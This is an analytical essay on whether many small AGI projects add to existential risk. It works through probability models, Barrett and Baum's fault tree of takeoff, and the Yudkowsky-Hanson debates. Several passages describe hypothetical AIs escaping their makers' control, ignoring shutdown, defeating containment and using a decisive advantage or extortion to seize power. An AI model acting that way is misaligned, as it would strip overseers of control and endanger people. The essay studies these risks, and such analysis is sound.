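# Do many small AGI projects raise existential risk, or are most of them not credible?

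## The two arguments and the arithmetic behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, at about human level or above. Narrow AI handles one kind of task. The chess program Deep Blue, for example, could beat Garry Kasparov but do almost nothing else. An AGI project is any organised effort, from one hobbyist to a large company, whose stated or evident aim is to build AGI. A few companies lead the field. The many small projects have far fewer staff and far less computing power than the leaders at the same date.

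Some researchers think that an AGI could escape its makers' control and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another disaster from which humanity could never recover. If they are right, then on one view every additional AGI project is another chance of disaster. On another view, most projects have no realistic chance of building AGI, so it makes little difference whether there are ten such projects or a thousand.

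Both views usually assume some form of takeoff, in which an AI's capability rises far above that of humans. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) describes the classic version, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. The improved AI builds a better one, and the process repeats until it produces a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. A hard takeoff happens too fast for anyone to intervene, while a soft takeoff is slow enough that people can. Either kind is uncontrolled if people cannot stop or correct the AI.

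Loss of control is a looser term, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of it in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the AI must operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A system that ignored shutdown commands for an hour, until an engineer cut the power, would arguably meet the European definition but not this one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes a passive kind, in which people cede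 control to AI. The dispute over the number of projects is mostly about the active kind, in which an AI acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

### The two arguments

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a compact statement of the first argument in a comment on Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note about merging Western AGI efforts. Scher compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned AIs, which do what their makers intend, and some are misaligned. More projects means more draws. As premises:

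1. Anyone who builds an AGI runs some risk of building one that escapes control.
2. A single uncontrolled AGI could be enough for catastrophe, because well-behaved AGIs elsewhere could not be relied on to stop it.
3. The outcomes of different projects are at least partly independent.
4. So each additional project raises the chance that at least one of them ends in catastrophe.

The second argument starts a step earlier, before anyone has drawn a ball:

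1. A project can cause this kind of catastrophe only if it first reaches dangerous capability.
2. Getting there takes a workable method, able people, a great deal of computing power, and results along the way that show the method is working.
3. Most self-declared AGI projects lack these things and have no realistic prospect of acquiring them.
4. So most projects add almost nothing to the danger, and a count of projects is a poor measure of it.

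A project is credible if it passes the test in the second premise. Taken strictly, the two conclusions are compatible, and the disagreement is about how much risk the projects add. A project with one chance in a billion of ending the world does raise the risk, but by almost nothing.

The urn argument depends heavily on its second premise, which Scher defended by claiming that attack is easier than defence where human survival is at stake. Scher's reasons were that people are easy to kill, that an attacker can extort a great deal by threatening a few of them, and that technologies such as engineered pandemics seem to favour the attacker. Scher conceded that killing everyone with current technology would be hard, but thought extortion would probably be enough to seize power. If defence were easier than Scher claimed, a well-behaved AGI that arrived first could contain a bad one that arrived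 later, and extra projects would matter less. They might even help, since one responsible project could find a reliable method of alignment and share it with the rest. Scher called this plausible but not very likely in a world of many uncoordinated projects, partly because companies would have to give valuable secrets to their competitors.

### Splitting the risk in two

To compare the arguments it helps to write a project's risk as a product:

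r = a × b

Here a is the chance that the project reaches dangerous capability within some stated period, and b is the chance that, if it does, it loses control of its AI with catastrophic results. The urn analogy leaves out a because every draw represents an AGI that somebody has already built, which is why Scher could sum up the advice as taking "a 5% misalignment risk as few times as we have to". Four such draws carry a combined risk of about 19%, and a hundred make disaster nearly certain, but a project that never builds an AGI adds no draws.

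For several projects whose outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them avoid catastrophe is the product of their separate chances of avoiding it. The chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

total risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − r) for short.

When every r is small, the total risk is close to the sum of the r's. Adding a project when the total risk is already R raises the total by (1 − R) × r, so a new project adds less risk when R is higher.

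This example uses invented figures, not estimates. Four large projects each have a 50% chance of reaching dangerous capability (a = 0.5) and, if they reach it, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe (b = 0.05). Each project's risk is then r = 0.025, and the four together carry a risk of 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 9.6%. If 100 small projects are added, each ten times as careless (b = 0.5) but with only a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching dangerous capability, the total risk rises to about 9.7%. If each small project instead has a 1% chance of reaching it, the total rises to about 45%.

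| The 100 small projects (invented figures) | Their own combined risk | Total with the four large projects |
|---|---|---|
| None exist | 0% | 9.6% |
| a = 0.00001, b = 0.5 | 0.05% | 9.7% |
| a = 0.002, b = 0.5 | 9.5% | 18% |
| a = 0.01, b = 0.05 | 4.9% | 14% |
| a = 0.01, b = 0.5 | 39% | 45% |

The dispute is therefore about the size of a. Carelessness cannot make up for a tiny a, because b can never exceed 1. In the second row, doubling b from 0.5 to certain disaster raises the small projects' combined risk only from 0.05% to 0.1%. Adding more small projects does not help much either, since at a = 0.00001 it would take about 20,000 of them to match the risk from the four large ones. At a = 0.002, or one chance in 500, a hundred are enough. Most of the disagreement is over where a falls between those two values, which cannot be read directly from a project's finances.

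Several factors could raise or lower *a*. In *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) used a project's size as a rough proxy for its capacity to build AGI, but warned that size could mislead. Talent, funding, computing power, management and the soundness of the technical approach also matter, and AGI experts disagree about which approaches are sound. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal gave a reason to set *a* higher than a small team's budget would suggest. Bergal observed that large organisations made most of the progress at the frontier, but that smaller teams were close behind and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources.

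However, reproducing a result is easier than getting it first. Bergal's observation supports a high value of a for small teams in the years after a large developer has built AGI, but it is much weaker evidence about their chance of building it first. The value of a should therefore be given for a specific period. The argument also depends again on whether the first AGI could defend the world against later ones, and Bergal considered the case in which it could not.

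Dismissing the small projects also requires great confidence. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that a is one in 100,000 for all the small projects in the example, but allows a 10% chance that the whole field has been misjudged and that a is really 1%. Averaged over the two possibilities, the small projects' combined risk is about 4%, roughly eighty times what it would be if a were certainly one in 100,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that a is 1%.

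Nobody has measured b for any project, large or small. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but supported continued monitoring of the abilities that would make them possible. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind, and that there was too little evidence to show how their behaviour would scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that August, gave a stronger warning, citing early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are "an imminent concern".

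A project's choices partly determine b. Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the affected systems are, what access the AI has to the internet or cloud computing, and what it may do, such as run code or move money. A two-person team that gives its AI an open connection and a credit card does badly on access and permissions, whatever its budget. The tenfold gap in carelessness in the invented example is still an assumption, and it favors the first argument.

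### When projects share an idea

The formula multiplies the projects' chances as if they were independent, but real projects draw on the same papers, hire from the same departments and often rely on the same method.

The 100 small projects with a = 0.01 and b = 0.5 contributed 39% when they were independent. If they are instead all pursuing one idea, which has a 1% chance of working, they contribute about 1% together, and the total with the four large projects is about 10.5% instead of 45%. This is because none of them reaches dangerous capability if the idea fails. If it works, they all do, and since each then has a separate 50% chance of losing control, at least one catastrophe is practically certain.

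Each project still has a 1% chance of success and an r of 0.005, and the expected number of catastrophes is still one half. In the independent case, those catastrophes are spread across many possible futures. In the shared case, they all occur in the one future in a hundred where the idea works. That future has about fifty of them, but one is already enough, so the other forty-nine add nothing to the risk. A hundred projects copying one recipe therefore count as roughly one project with many chances to mishandle it, and they pose less risk than a hundred projects with unrelated ideas would, if those ideas are any good.

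The same reasoning applies to b. Suppose the four large projects all rely on one safety method, which has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw. Their combined risk is then 5% times the chance that at least one of them reaches dangerous capability, or about 4.7%, which is about half the figure for four independent methods. Sharing a method lowers the chance that at least one project fails, but it also means that when one does, the others have the same flaw and can't help.

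### Six conditions for a catastrophe

Barrett and Baum offer a way of checking where the number of projects enters. Their model is a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works backwards through the events that could combine to cause it. Risk analysts have long used such trees to study the safety of nuclear power plants, both to find the critical combinations of failures and, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains, to estimate how probable they are. An AND gate in the tree means that every event beneath it must happen; an OR gate means that any one of them will do. The disaster in this case is a takeoff that produces a superintelligence with a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to dominate the world, which it then uses to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions sit under AND gates, so that removing any one of them prevents the outcome:

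1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
2. Somebody creates a seed AI that can start the process.
3. Containment fails, so that the AI gains a decisive advantage.
4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

The first two conditions correspond roughly to a and the other four to b. A single project causes a failure only if all six conditions hold (an AND gate), so a and b are multiplied. One failure in any project is enough (an OR gate), which gives the formula for the total.

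The number of projects does not affect the first condition, because whether self-improvement can lead to superintelligence has the same answer for all of them. This is the most basic reason why projects are never fully independent. If the answer is no, even a million projects would be harmless, at least in this scenario. The fifth condition also depends mainly on how advanced minds work. Some writers think that a sufficiently intelligent AI would become cooperative on its own. Others, following Stephen Omohundro's work on AI motivation, answer that even a goal like playing good chess could lead an AI to hoard the world's resources to play better.

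A companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum, 2017), suggests quantifying the second condition using the rate at which new actors appear who would try to build a superintelligence if they had the resources. If such actors appear at random, at an average of λ a year, and each brings a risk r, then the chance of at least one catastrophe within T years is 1 − e^(−λrT). With a hundred arrivals expected and r = 0.005, this gives 39%, the same as before. The qualification about resources matters as much as the rate, because someone who would build a superintelligence but lacks the resources adds to λ but has an r of almost zero.

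Having more projects could make the third condition either more or less likely to hold. Barrett and Baum note that some developers might use no containment at all, because they cannot, because they think it would not work, or because they want their AI to gain the advantage. As the number of capable projects grows, so does the chance that at least one will use no containment. But one form of containment in the model is enforcement by other AIs, which requires that other AIs exist and are willing and able to act. The sixth condition is similar, since rival AIs might deter one another. However, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that deterrence may be hopeless once an AI has a decisive advantage.

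The fourth condition depends on which kind of failure is most likely. Barrett and Baum's list of ways that an attempt at safe goals can fail includes a flaw in the theory, an error in carrying it out, and interference by an adversary such as a competing team. Projects that share a theory share its flaws, so an extra project adds little risk of the first kind. But each team makes its own coding errors, so more teams mean more errors, as well as more potential adversaries.

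In their summary of the model, Fitzgerald and colleagues say that risk management can target conditions two, three, four and six. The number of projects can affect the same four conditions, so limiting that number is one of several risk-management tools that work on the same parts of the problem.

Barrett and Baum gave the model no probabilities because they thought many of the parameters were too uncertain. The model covers takeoff through self-improvement but leaves out the slow, passive loss of control. Barrett and Baum also don't count the mere existence of an all-powerful AI as a catastrophe, though they call this position contestable and don't endorse it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* argues more broadly that analyses in the literature on catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for setting priorities or risk thresholds.

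### Three routes from number to risk

The calculation so far covers only the risk from what an extra project might itself build. Each extra project is an independent try that adds another factor to the product, and when a is tiny, it adds almost no risk this way. A project can raise risk in two other ways, through its effects on everyone else, even when a is tiny.

One is pressure to cut safety. Rivals who fear losing a race may skip precautions, which raises b across the field. This effect depends on whether competitors believe the newcomer could succeed. In the invented example, suppose the 100 small projects have no chance of success, but the four large developers take them seriously enough to hurry, and b for the large developers rises from 0.05 to 0.06. The total risk then rises from 9.6% to 11.5%. That increase is about forty times the one the small projects caused through their own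 attempts at a = 0.00001. Competition could also lower b if developers tried to outdo each other on safety.

The other is the sharing of partial results. A group that could never finish an AGI may still publish work that raises *a* for a project that could. If the small projects' published work lifts *a* for the four large developers from 0.5 to 0.6, the total again comes to 11.5%. Published safety work would lower the total by reducing *b*. Sharing can raise each project's chance of success, but it also makes the projects more alike, so their successes become less independent.

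Models can also spread through theft. In an illustration with deliberately made-up numbers, Scher gave a thief a 50% chance of stealing the AI from a single central project. If three projects with different defences split the work, and the thief's divided effort cuts the chance to 33% at each, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. A stolen model immediately gives its new owner a high a, however small the owner's own project was.

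## Yudkowsky's 2008 assessment of AGI researchers

In the blog post *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky (2008) assessed AGI projects' chances of reaching dangerous capability by looking at the people running them. He argued that almost none of the AGI researchers of the time could build an AGI, but that all of them together might.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI theorist who never went to college. In 2000 he led the founding of the Singularity Institute for AI (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). He wanted to build "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that would reliably act in humanity's interest. Ben Goertzel, who founded the AGI conference series and ran the AGI company Novamente, had the impression that Yudkowsky hoped in those years to solve the problem personally, before anyone else built an unfriendly AGI (Goertzel 2015, *Superintelligence*). If so, Yudkowsky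 was assessing his own competitors, including Goertzel.

The field was tiny. Its first full conference, held in Memphis in March 2008, drew just over 130 attendees and accepted 49 of 66 submitted papers (AGI-08, 2008). The press release, *taking ai to next level* (2008), described the attendees as mostly PhD scientists from university and corporate labs. For *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) surveyed 21 people at the next year's conference. Eleven were academics, six of them still PhD students, while two worked for major corporations and one was a patent attorney. In October 2008, Goertzel's *Contemporary Approaches to Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* reviewed projects including Cyc, a vast hand-written store of common-sense facts, and his own OpenCog, an open-source program that combines several AI methods.

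### The case against credibility

At one of the first AGI conferences, Yudkowsky met a man who led a funded project at a major corporation whose declared goal was to build AGI. The man had better credentials than Yudkowsky, many more years of experience and plenty of computing power. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the law should stop people like this. When Yudkowsky mentioned evolutionary psychology at lunch, he learned that the man was a creationist.

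Yudkowsky concluded from this that someone who rejects evolution cannot understand thinking well enough to build a mind, and that nobody has to pass a test before starting an AGI project. He found the researchers ordinary, though he had expected work with such enormous consequences to attract exceptional people, or at least people who were trying to be exceptional. He placed them above the average attendee of a mainstream AI conference, but well below leading figures such as John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, or Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google.

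Yudkowsky explained this by a selection effect. In the early days of AI, somebody as able as McCarthy would try to build a general intelligence because nobody knew how hard it was, and McCarthy eventually realised he couldn't do it. By 2008, someone like Norvig knew in advance what was out of reach and had a successful career in mainstream AI. That left AGI to people who had not noticed the difficulty. Yudkowsky described programmers who wanted to build "a really big semantic net" (a web of linked concepts), and postdocs who had thought up a design and couldn't let it go. He allowed for exceptions, but said this pattern was why he didn't panic whenever another project promised general intelligence within five years.

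There is some evidence for the effect. Most of the AGI researchers surveyed by Goertzel and colleagues expected AGI fairly soon. In a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI, 41% thought computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. The two polls asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but AGI does seem to have attracted optimists. They may have been right that AGI was near but wrong that they would be the ones to build it. Language models have since passed versions of the Turing test, the first milestone in the AGI survey, by holding conversations in which people take them for human.

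The selection effect also describes the typical researcher, while the risk depends on the best few, such as Shane Legg. Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Legg, a former employee, suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" for a book title. *Shane Legg*, a biographical article, adds that he received a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute and co-founded DeepMind in 2010, two years after Yudkowsky's post. Google bought DeepMind, now one of the leading AI developers, in 2014. Dismissing everyone in this small circle would therefore have meant missing a founder of one of the few projects that mattered.

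However, DeepMind started small and then sold itself to Google. According to a book review of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. An estimate of a small project's chances therefore has to include the chance that it finds a rich buyer.

The selection effect may also make these projects more dangerous in one respect, even though it gives people a reason to fear them less. Someone who doesn't see how hard an AGI is to build probably doesn't see how hard it is to control. This misjudgment lowers the project's chance of success, *a*, and raises *b*, the chance of catastrophe if it does succeed.

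### Judging projects by their leaders

Goertzel objected in the comments on *Above-Average AI Scientists* that he did not trust Yudkowsky to assess people who thought very differently from Yudkowsky himself. He argued that intelligence has many sides, and that since nobody yet knew how to build an AGI, nobody knew which sides the job required. He also saw no reason why a creationist could not solve the scientific and engineering problems of building one, because beliefs about the origin of the universe are separate from an understanding of the mind. Another commenter listed religious thinkers who had made major contributions to the theory of rationality, starting with Thomas Bayes, and also mentioned Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of copying DNA and denied that HIV causes AIDS.

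Yudkowsky replied that he was making only broad distinctions, and that mathematical ability, for example, is hard to fake in conversation. He took more seriously a point the economist Robin Hanson had raised the day before, that Yudkowsky's impressions of who was brilliant might match people's reputations only because he and everyone else were using the same superficial cues. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this was a strong point but kept his judgment because he had no better standard.

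Goertzel's case shows how unreliable Yudkowsky's cues can be, since one counts against him and another arguably counts in his favor. Yudkowsky had counted openness to psychic powers as a sign that someone lacked the expertise to build a mind, and in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel said he strongly suspected that precognition and extrasensory perception exist. But Yudkowsky also exempted from his criticism anyone who "speaks fluent Bayesian", meaning anyone comfortable reasoning with probabilities, and Goertzel had invented a system of probabilistic logic for his AGI design.

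The test also assumes a particular route to AGI. Yudkowsky criticised nearly everyone in the field for rushing to write code instead of first finding a precise theory. A leader's understanding of minds is a good guide to a project's prospects if what the field lacks is a deep theory of mind, but a much weaker one if it lacks computing power, data and competent engineering. The AGI designs of 2008 failed to produce today's leading models, as Yudkowsky expected, but this doesn't show that his way of judging people was sound. The designs could have failed because of their methods and budgets, whatever their leaders believed about evolution.

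### How the group could succeed where its members fail

Yudkowsky wrote that individual AGI researchers were not dangerous: "Only the mob of them is dangerous". He argued that researchers could learn from one another's partial successes and accumulate tricks that worked, until together these amounted to an AI.

Yudkowsky argued from natural selection that a crowd of mediocre engineers might produce a mind if they kept and shared their lucky successes. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding or planning, by generating random variations and building on the few that helped. He put even an average engineer "at least six levels higher" than evolution. When a reader asked what this meant, he explained that a year of an engineer's effort seemed to achieve about as much as a million years of evolution, so each level is a factor of ten.

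The comparison is also a warning about safety, because Yudkowsky expected the crowd to have about as much precise control over its AI as evolution had over us. People who reach a working system by accumulating tricks may not know why it works, so they have little basis for predicting what it will do. In the terms used earlier, the community could have a substantial *a* and a very high *b*, even though each member's *a* was close to zero.

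The comparison is nearly useless for estimating how long AGI would take. Life is about 3.5 billion years old, which at Yudkowsky's rate equals 3,500 person-years of engineering. The 130 people at the Memphis conference could have finished that by about 2035. But the rate was a guess, and if it is a thousand times too generous, they would need 27,000 years. Evolution also tested vast numbers of organisms in parallel and had a built-in measure of success, since whatever failed to reproduce disappeared. AGI researchers in 2008 had no agreed measure of partial success, which made it hard to recognise lucky successes and retain them.

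A simple model shows how much sharing could matter. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AGI needs ten separate discoveries and each project has a 10% chance of making any one of them. A project working alone has a 0.1¹⁰ chance of making all ten, or one in ten billion. If *n* projects publish everything, only one of them needs to make each discovery, and the chance that they make all ten between them is (1 − 0.9ⁿ)¹⁰.

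| Number of projects | Chance that any succeeds, if all keep their results secret | Chance that the community has all ten discoveries, if all publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10 | 1 in 1 billion | 1.4% |
| 20 | 1 in 500 million | 27% |
| 50 | 1 in 200 million | 95% |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 99.97% |

Secret projects have a negligible chance of success, however many there are. With open publication, going from nine projects to ten nearly doubles the community's chance of making all ten discoveries, from 0.7% to 1.4%. This is the strongest argument for counting projects that are not credible on their own. But the number of projects matters only because of what they publish. If 25 of the 50 projects in the table kept everything secret, the chance that the published work contained all ten discoveries would fall from 95% to 47%. Once there are a hundred openly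 publishing projects, closing half of them barely reduces the chance, which fits Yudkowsky's later view that somebody will always build AGI.

The model generously assumes that the discoveries are independent and fit together, though a trick that improves Cyc may be useless in OpenCog. It also assumes that every project could make every discovery. If one of the ten requires more computing power than any small project can afford, small projects cannot complete the set, however many of them there are, though they could still supply the other nine to a large company.

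AGI researchers disagreed about whether progress would accumulate like this. Many of those surveyed by Goertzel and colleagues thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people. One took a view closer to Yudkowsky's, that AGIs would be built on "tools that have been developed from previous tools".

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that an AI assembled this way would be dangerous. The commenter argued that an AGI cobbled together from half-baked theories would be about as able to improve itself as a person is to perform neurosurgery on themselves. This is a serious objection to the idea that accumulated tricks would lead straight to a takeoff, a question that Yudkowsky and Hanson debated at length. The objection is weaker if the community keeps improving the AI from outside.

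### Google search and the route to today's models

James Miller, another commenter, thought that Yudkowsky was looking for AGI in the wrong place. Miller argued that most useful innovation comes from gradual improvements to existing products. Google search, for example, might get better at understanding requests until it could pass a Turing test, without Google needing a precise theory of self-improvement. On this view, fifty people of modest ability were worth far more than one genius. Carl Shulman answered that a few brilliant people with many competent assistants might well beat a slightly larger group of brilliant people, but that this did not make competent people a substitute for brilliant ones. Yudkowsky replied that he had never said ordinary researchers could not contribute, only that "they couldn't have cracked it".

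Miller got a good deal right. Today's leading models came from well-funded companies, which improved them step by step without a precise theory of intelligence. Google was also more interested in AGI than some other commenters supposed. In 2011 the Singularity Institute told the charity evaluator GiveWell that a friend of its community had joined "Google's AGI team" (GiveWell, 2011). But the models did not grow out of a search engine. DeepMind and OpenAI both set out to build AGI, and each began as a small organisation that then had to secure enormous amounts of computing power. The *Book review* concludes from the examples of OpenAI and Anthropic that a company could, with difficulty, raise enough money for this without selling itself to a giant.

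Outsiders had trouble predicting which companies would matter. In 2015 Goertzel named Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM as the companies driving AI progress. His list could not have included OpenAI, founded that December, or Anthropic, founded in 2021.

OpenAI was able to build its GPT models because Google researchers had published the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, in 2017. Yudkowsky was right that partial successes would spread and accumulate, but most of the important ones came from mainstream machine learning, and far fewer came from the AGI conferences. A count of self-declared AGI projects in 2008 would have left out most of the people whose work led to today's systems.

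### Goertzel's case for open development

In 2008, the year of Yudkowsky's post, his Singularity Institute and Novamente jointly provided the first funding for one of these projects, OpenCog, as Goertzel recalled in a 2010 essay published by the futurist institute IEET. Goertzel also held the title of Director of Research at the Singularity Institute for a time. By 2010 the relationship had cooled, and people influenced by the Singularity Institute were telling Goertzel they hoped OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody. They were evidently more worried about individual projects than Yudkowsky was.

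Goertzel thought his critics were exaggerating the danger. He expected fairly gradual progress towards AGI, and considered a hard takeoff very unlikely before an AI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright human. He therefore thought researchers would have time to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and to study their ethics by experiment. He worried more about malicious people misusing an early AGI. He also pointed out that anyone who fully accepted his critics' position should stop publishing theories of how to build AGI, as well as stop building it.

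Not every AGI researcher was hostile to Yudkowsky's concerns. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told GiveWell (2011) that Moshe Looks, Google's lead AGI developer, had urged other developers to listen to Yudkowsky. Looks was endorsing the warning about unsafe AI, which has no bearing on Yudkowsky's low opinion of the field.

By 2015 Goertzel was defending open-source AGI as part of this disagreement. He accused Yudkowsky and Bostrom of "vanguardism", the belief that only a small elite could be trusted with the work. He argued that open code brings in insight from the whole world and would probably lead to several AGIs that balance one another. He guessed that this would prevent disasters better than a single project, but called the question open to debate. He also acknowledged that someone with bad aims could copy the code and develop it in private.

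Goertzel and Yudkowsky both expected that a community could build what its members could not build alone. Goertzel wanted to speed up that process because he thought many contributors would make the result safer, while Yudkowsky feared it because he thought nobody would understand the result well enough to control it. If either is right about how discoveries accumulate, limiting the number of projects would do little while the remaining ones kept publishing their methods and code.

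## The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate: could one small team take off?

Yudkowsky thought little of most AGI researchers, but he did not think a small team was bound to fail. In late 2008, he and Robin Hanson argued in a long series of blog posts about whether one AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a live debate from 2011 and some later essays. The argument that many small projects raise existential risk depends on the answer, because small projects that cannot produce a takeoff add almost nothing to the risk.

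Hanson and Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean a takeoff that is both fast and local. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective on the debate, quotes Yudkowsky's definition, in which the takeoff lasts weeks or hours and produces an AI far smarter than anything else around. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow very quickly, but he thought the whole economy would take off together.

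### Recursive self-improvement

Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull ahead through recursive self-improvement, which starts with a seed AI. The seed AI finds a better way to do part of its own thinking and rewrites itself to use it. The new version is better at AI research, so it finds improvements that the old version could not, and those make it better still.

The cycle can fizzle out. Suppose one unit of improvement makes possible a further k units, which make possible another k², and so on. If k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), so the AI ends up with two units when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, improvement continues until something outside the model stops it, such as a shortage of hardware. Yudkowsky gave much of his attention to what he called recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work or changes the competitor's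 own structure. A self-improving AI changes the system that does its thinking, while a programmer who writes better software still has the same brain.

Even a strong self-improvement cycle does not put one team far ahead if rivals can quickly copy each advance. If capability doubles every T weeks and rivals match each advance after D weeks, the leader is 2^(D/T) times as capable as they are. When capability doubles every two years, a six-month delay makes the leader only about 19% more capable. When it doubles every week, the same delay makes the leader about 67 million times as capable, but a one-week delay makes it only twice as capable.

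Yudkowsky expected T to be short and D to be long. AI designs in 2008 differed so much that an improvement to one usually didn't help another. He thought it would be much easier for an AI to modify its own code than to sell the modification to an AI built differently.

Yudkowsky also thought superhuman AI would take few new insights and little computing power, which would put it within reach of a small team. He guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI, and that perhaps only one or two of them were really important. He estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or possibly one from 1996. His own organisation, the Singularity Institute, hoped to be that small team. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, it was asking for money on its website in 2006 to build a self-improving AI.

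### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another unusually quickly. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements secret and uses them to improve the tools again. By the time it goes public, its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers what would convince them, if they were venture capitalists, that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He noted that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

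Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need an innovation comparable to human brains or industry. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who really believed in such a plan would not act that way.

Hanson then offered the real example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, with his team using each generation to make the next. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Hanson thought few people had been better placed to attempt an UberTool plan, since Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier and in more detail than almost anybody else. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. The tools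 did not seem to have made its members radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

Hanson doubted that a few extra insights would have saved the project. He thought most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He continued to argue in the 2011 live debate and afterwards that big architectural insights are rare. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still held that intelligence comes from having many tools, none of them fully general.

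Engelbart's failure is good evidence that foresight, a skilled team and a loop of mutual improvement are not enough to take over the world. It is weaker evidence about AI, because his tools could not do the research themselves. Yudkowsky made this point in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", where he argued that recursivity explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. But this doesn't settle how close an AI has to come to matching human researchers before its k passes 1, or whether a small team could afford to build one that good.

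### Would rivals keep one another in check?

On Yudkowsky's view, any team with the right idea, even a small one, has a high *a*. The first to succeed may also get so far ahead that well-behaved AIs elsewhere cannot stop it, which supports the second premise of the urn argument. On Hanson's view, a small project is weak because it has only a small share of the necessary pieces and must trade for the rest. Many projects of similar strength can then restrain one another, so extra projects might even lower the risk.

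Hanson backed this up with a list of factors that affect how far the best competitor in any industry pulls ahead. Yudkowsky agreed with most of it. A leader gains more when past wins help it win again, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when laws prevent competitors from sharing. It gains less when information leaks, when firms need supplies from one another, or when everybody uses the same standards. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced much smaller gaps between winners and losers than the origin of life did, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. He recommended that anyone worried about a dominant AI promote whatever narrows the gap.

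The list also includes the number of competitors. Hanson wrote that with more competitors, the best is further above the average but closer to the second best. This holds if each project's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve. The best of two projects then beats the other by 1.13 standard deviations on average. The gap between first and second is 0.54 with ten projects and 0.36 with a hundred. The leader's margin over the average project rises from 0.56 with two projects to 2.51 with a hundred.

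However, the result depends on how quality is distributed across projects. If it follows a power law, so that one rare insight can be worth more than everything else combined, the expected gap between first and second grows as more projects enter. A bell curve is a reasonable guess if an AI's quality is the sum of thousands of small choices, as Hanson believed. If quality depends on Yudkowsky's ten insights, the distribution would be lumpier. So having more rivals protects against one project pulling far ahead only if Hanson is right about how AI progress works.

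Yudkowsky also thought Hanson was worrying about the wrong thing. He replied that a mind more powerful than all its competitors could still be friendly if its goals gave it no reason to hurt people or order them about. He was concerned with the winner's goals, which a close race would not improve.

AIs could also balance one another without protecting humans. A commenter on the retrospective pointed out that Hanson expects AIs to replace humanity eventually, and is calmer about this than most people. Readers disagreed about what his view is. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts his estimate of the chance of AI doom below 1%. One commenter remembered him putting the chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI at about 30%, and another put his figure near 100%, but over a longer period.

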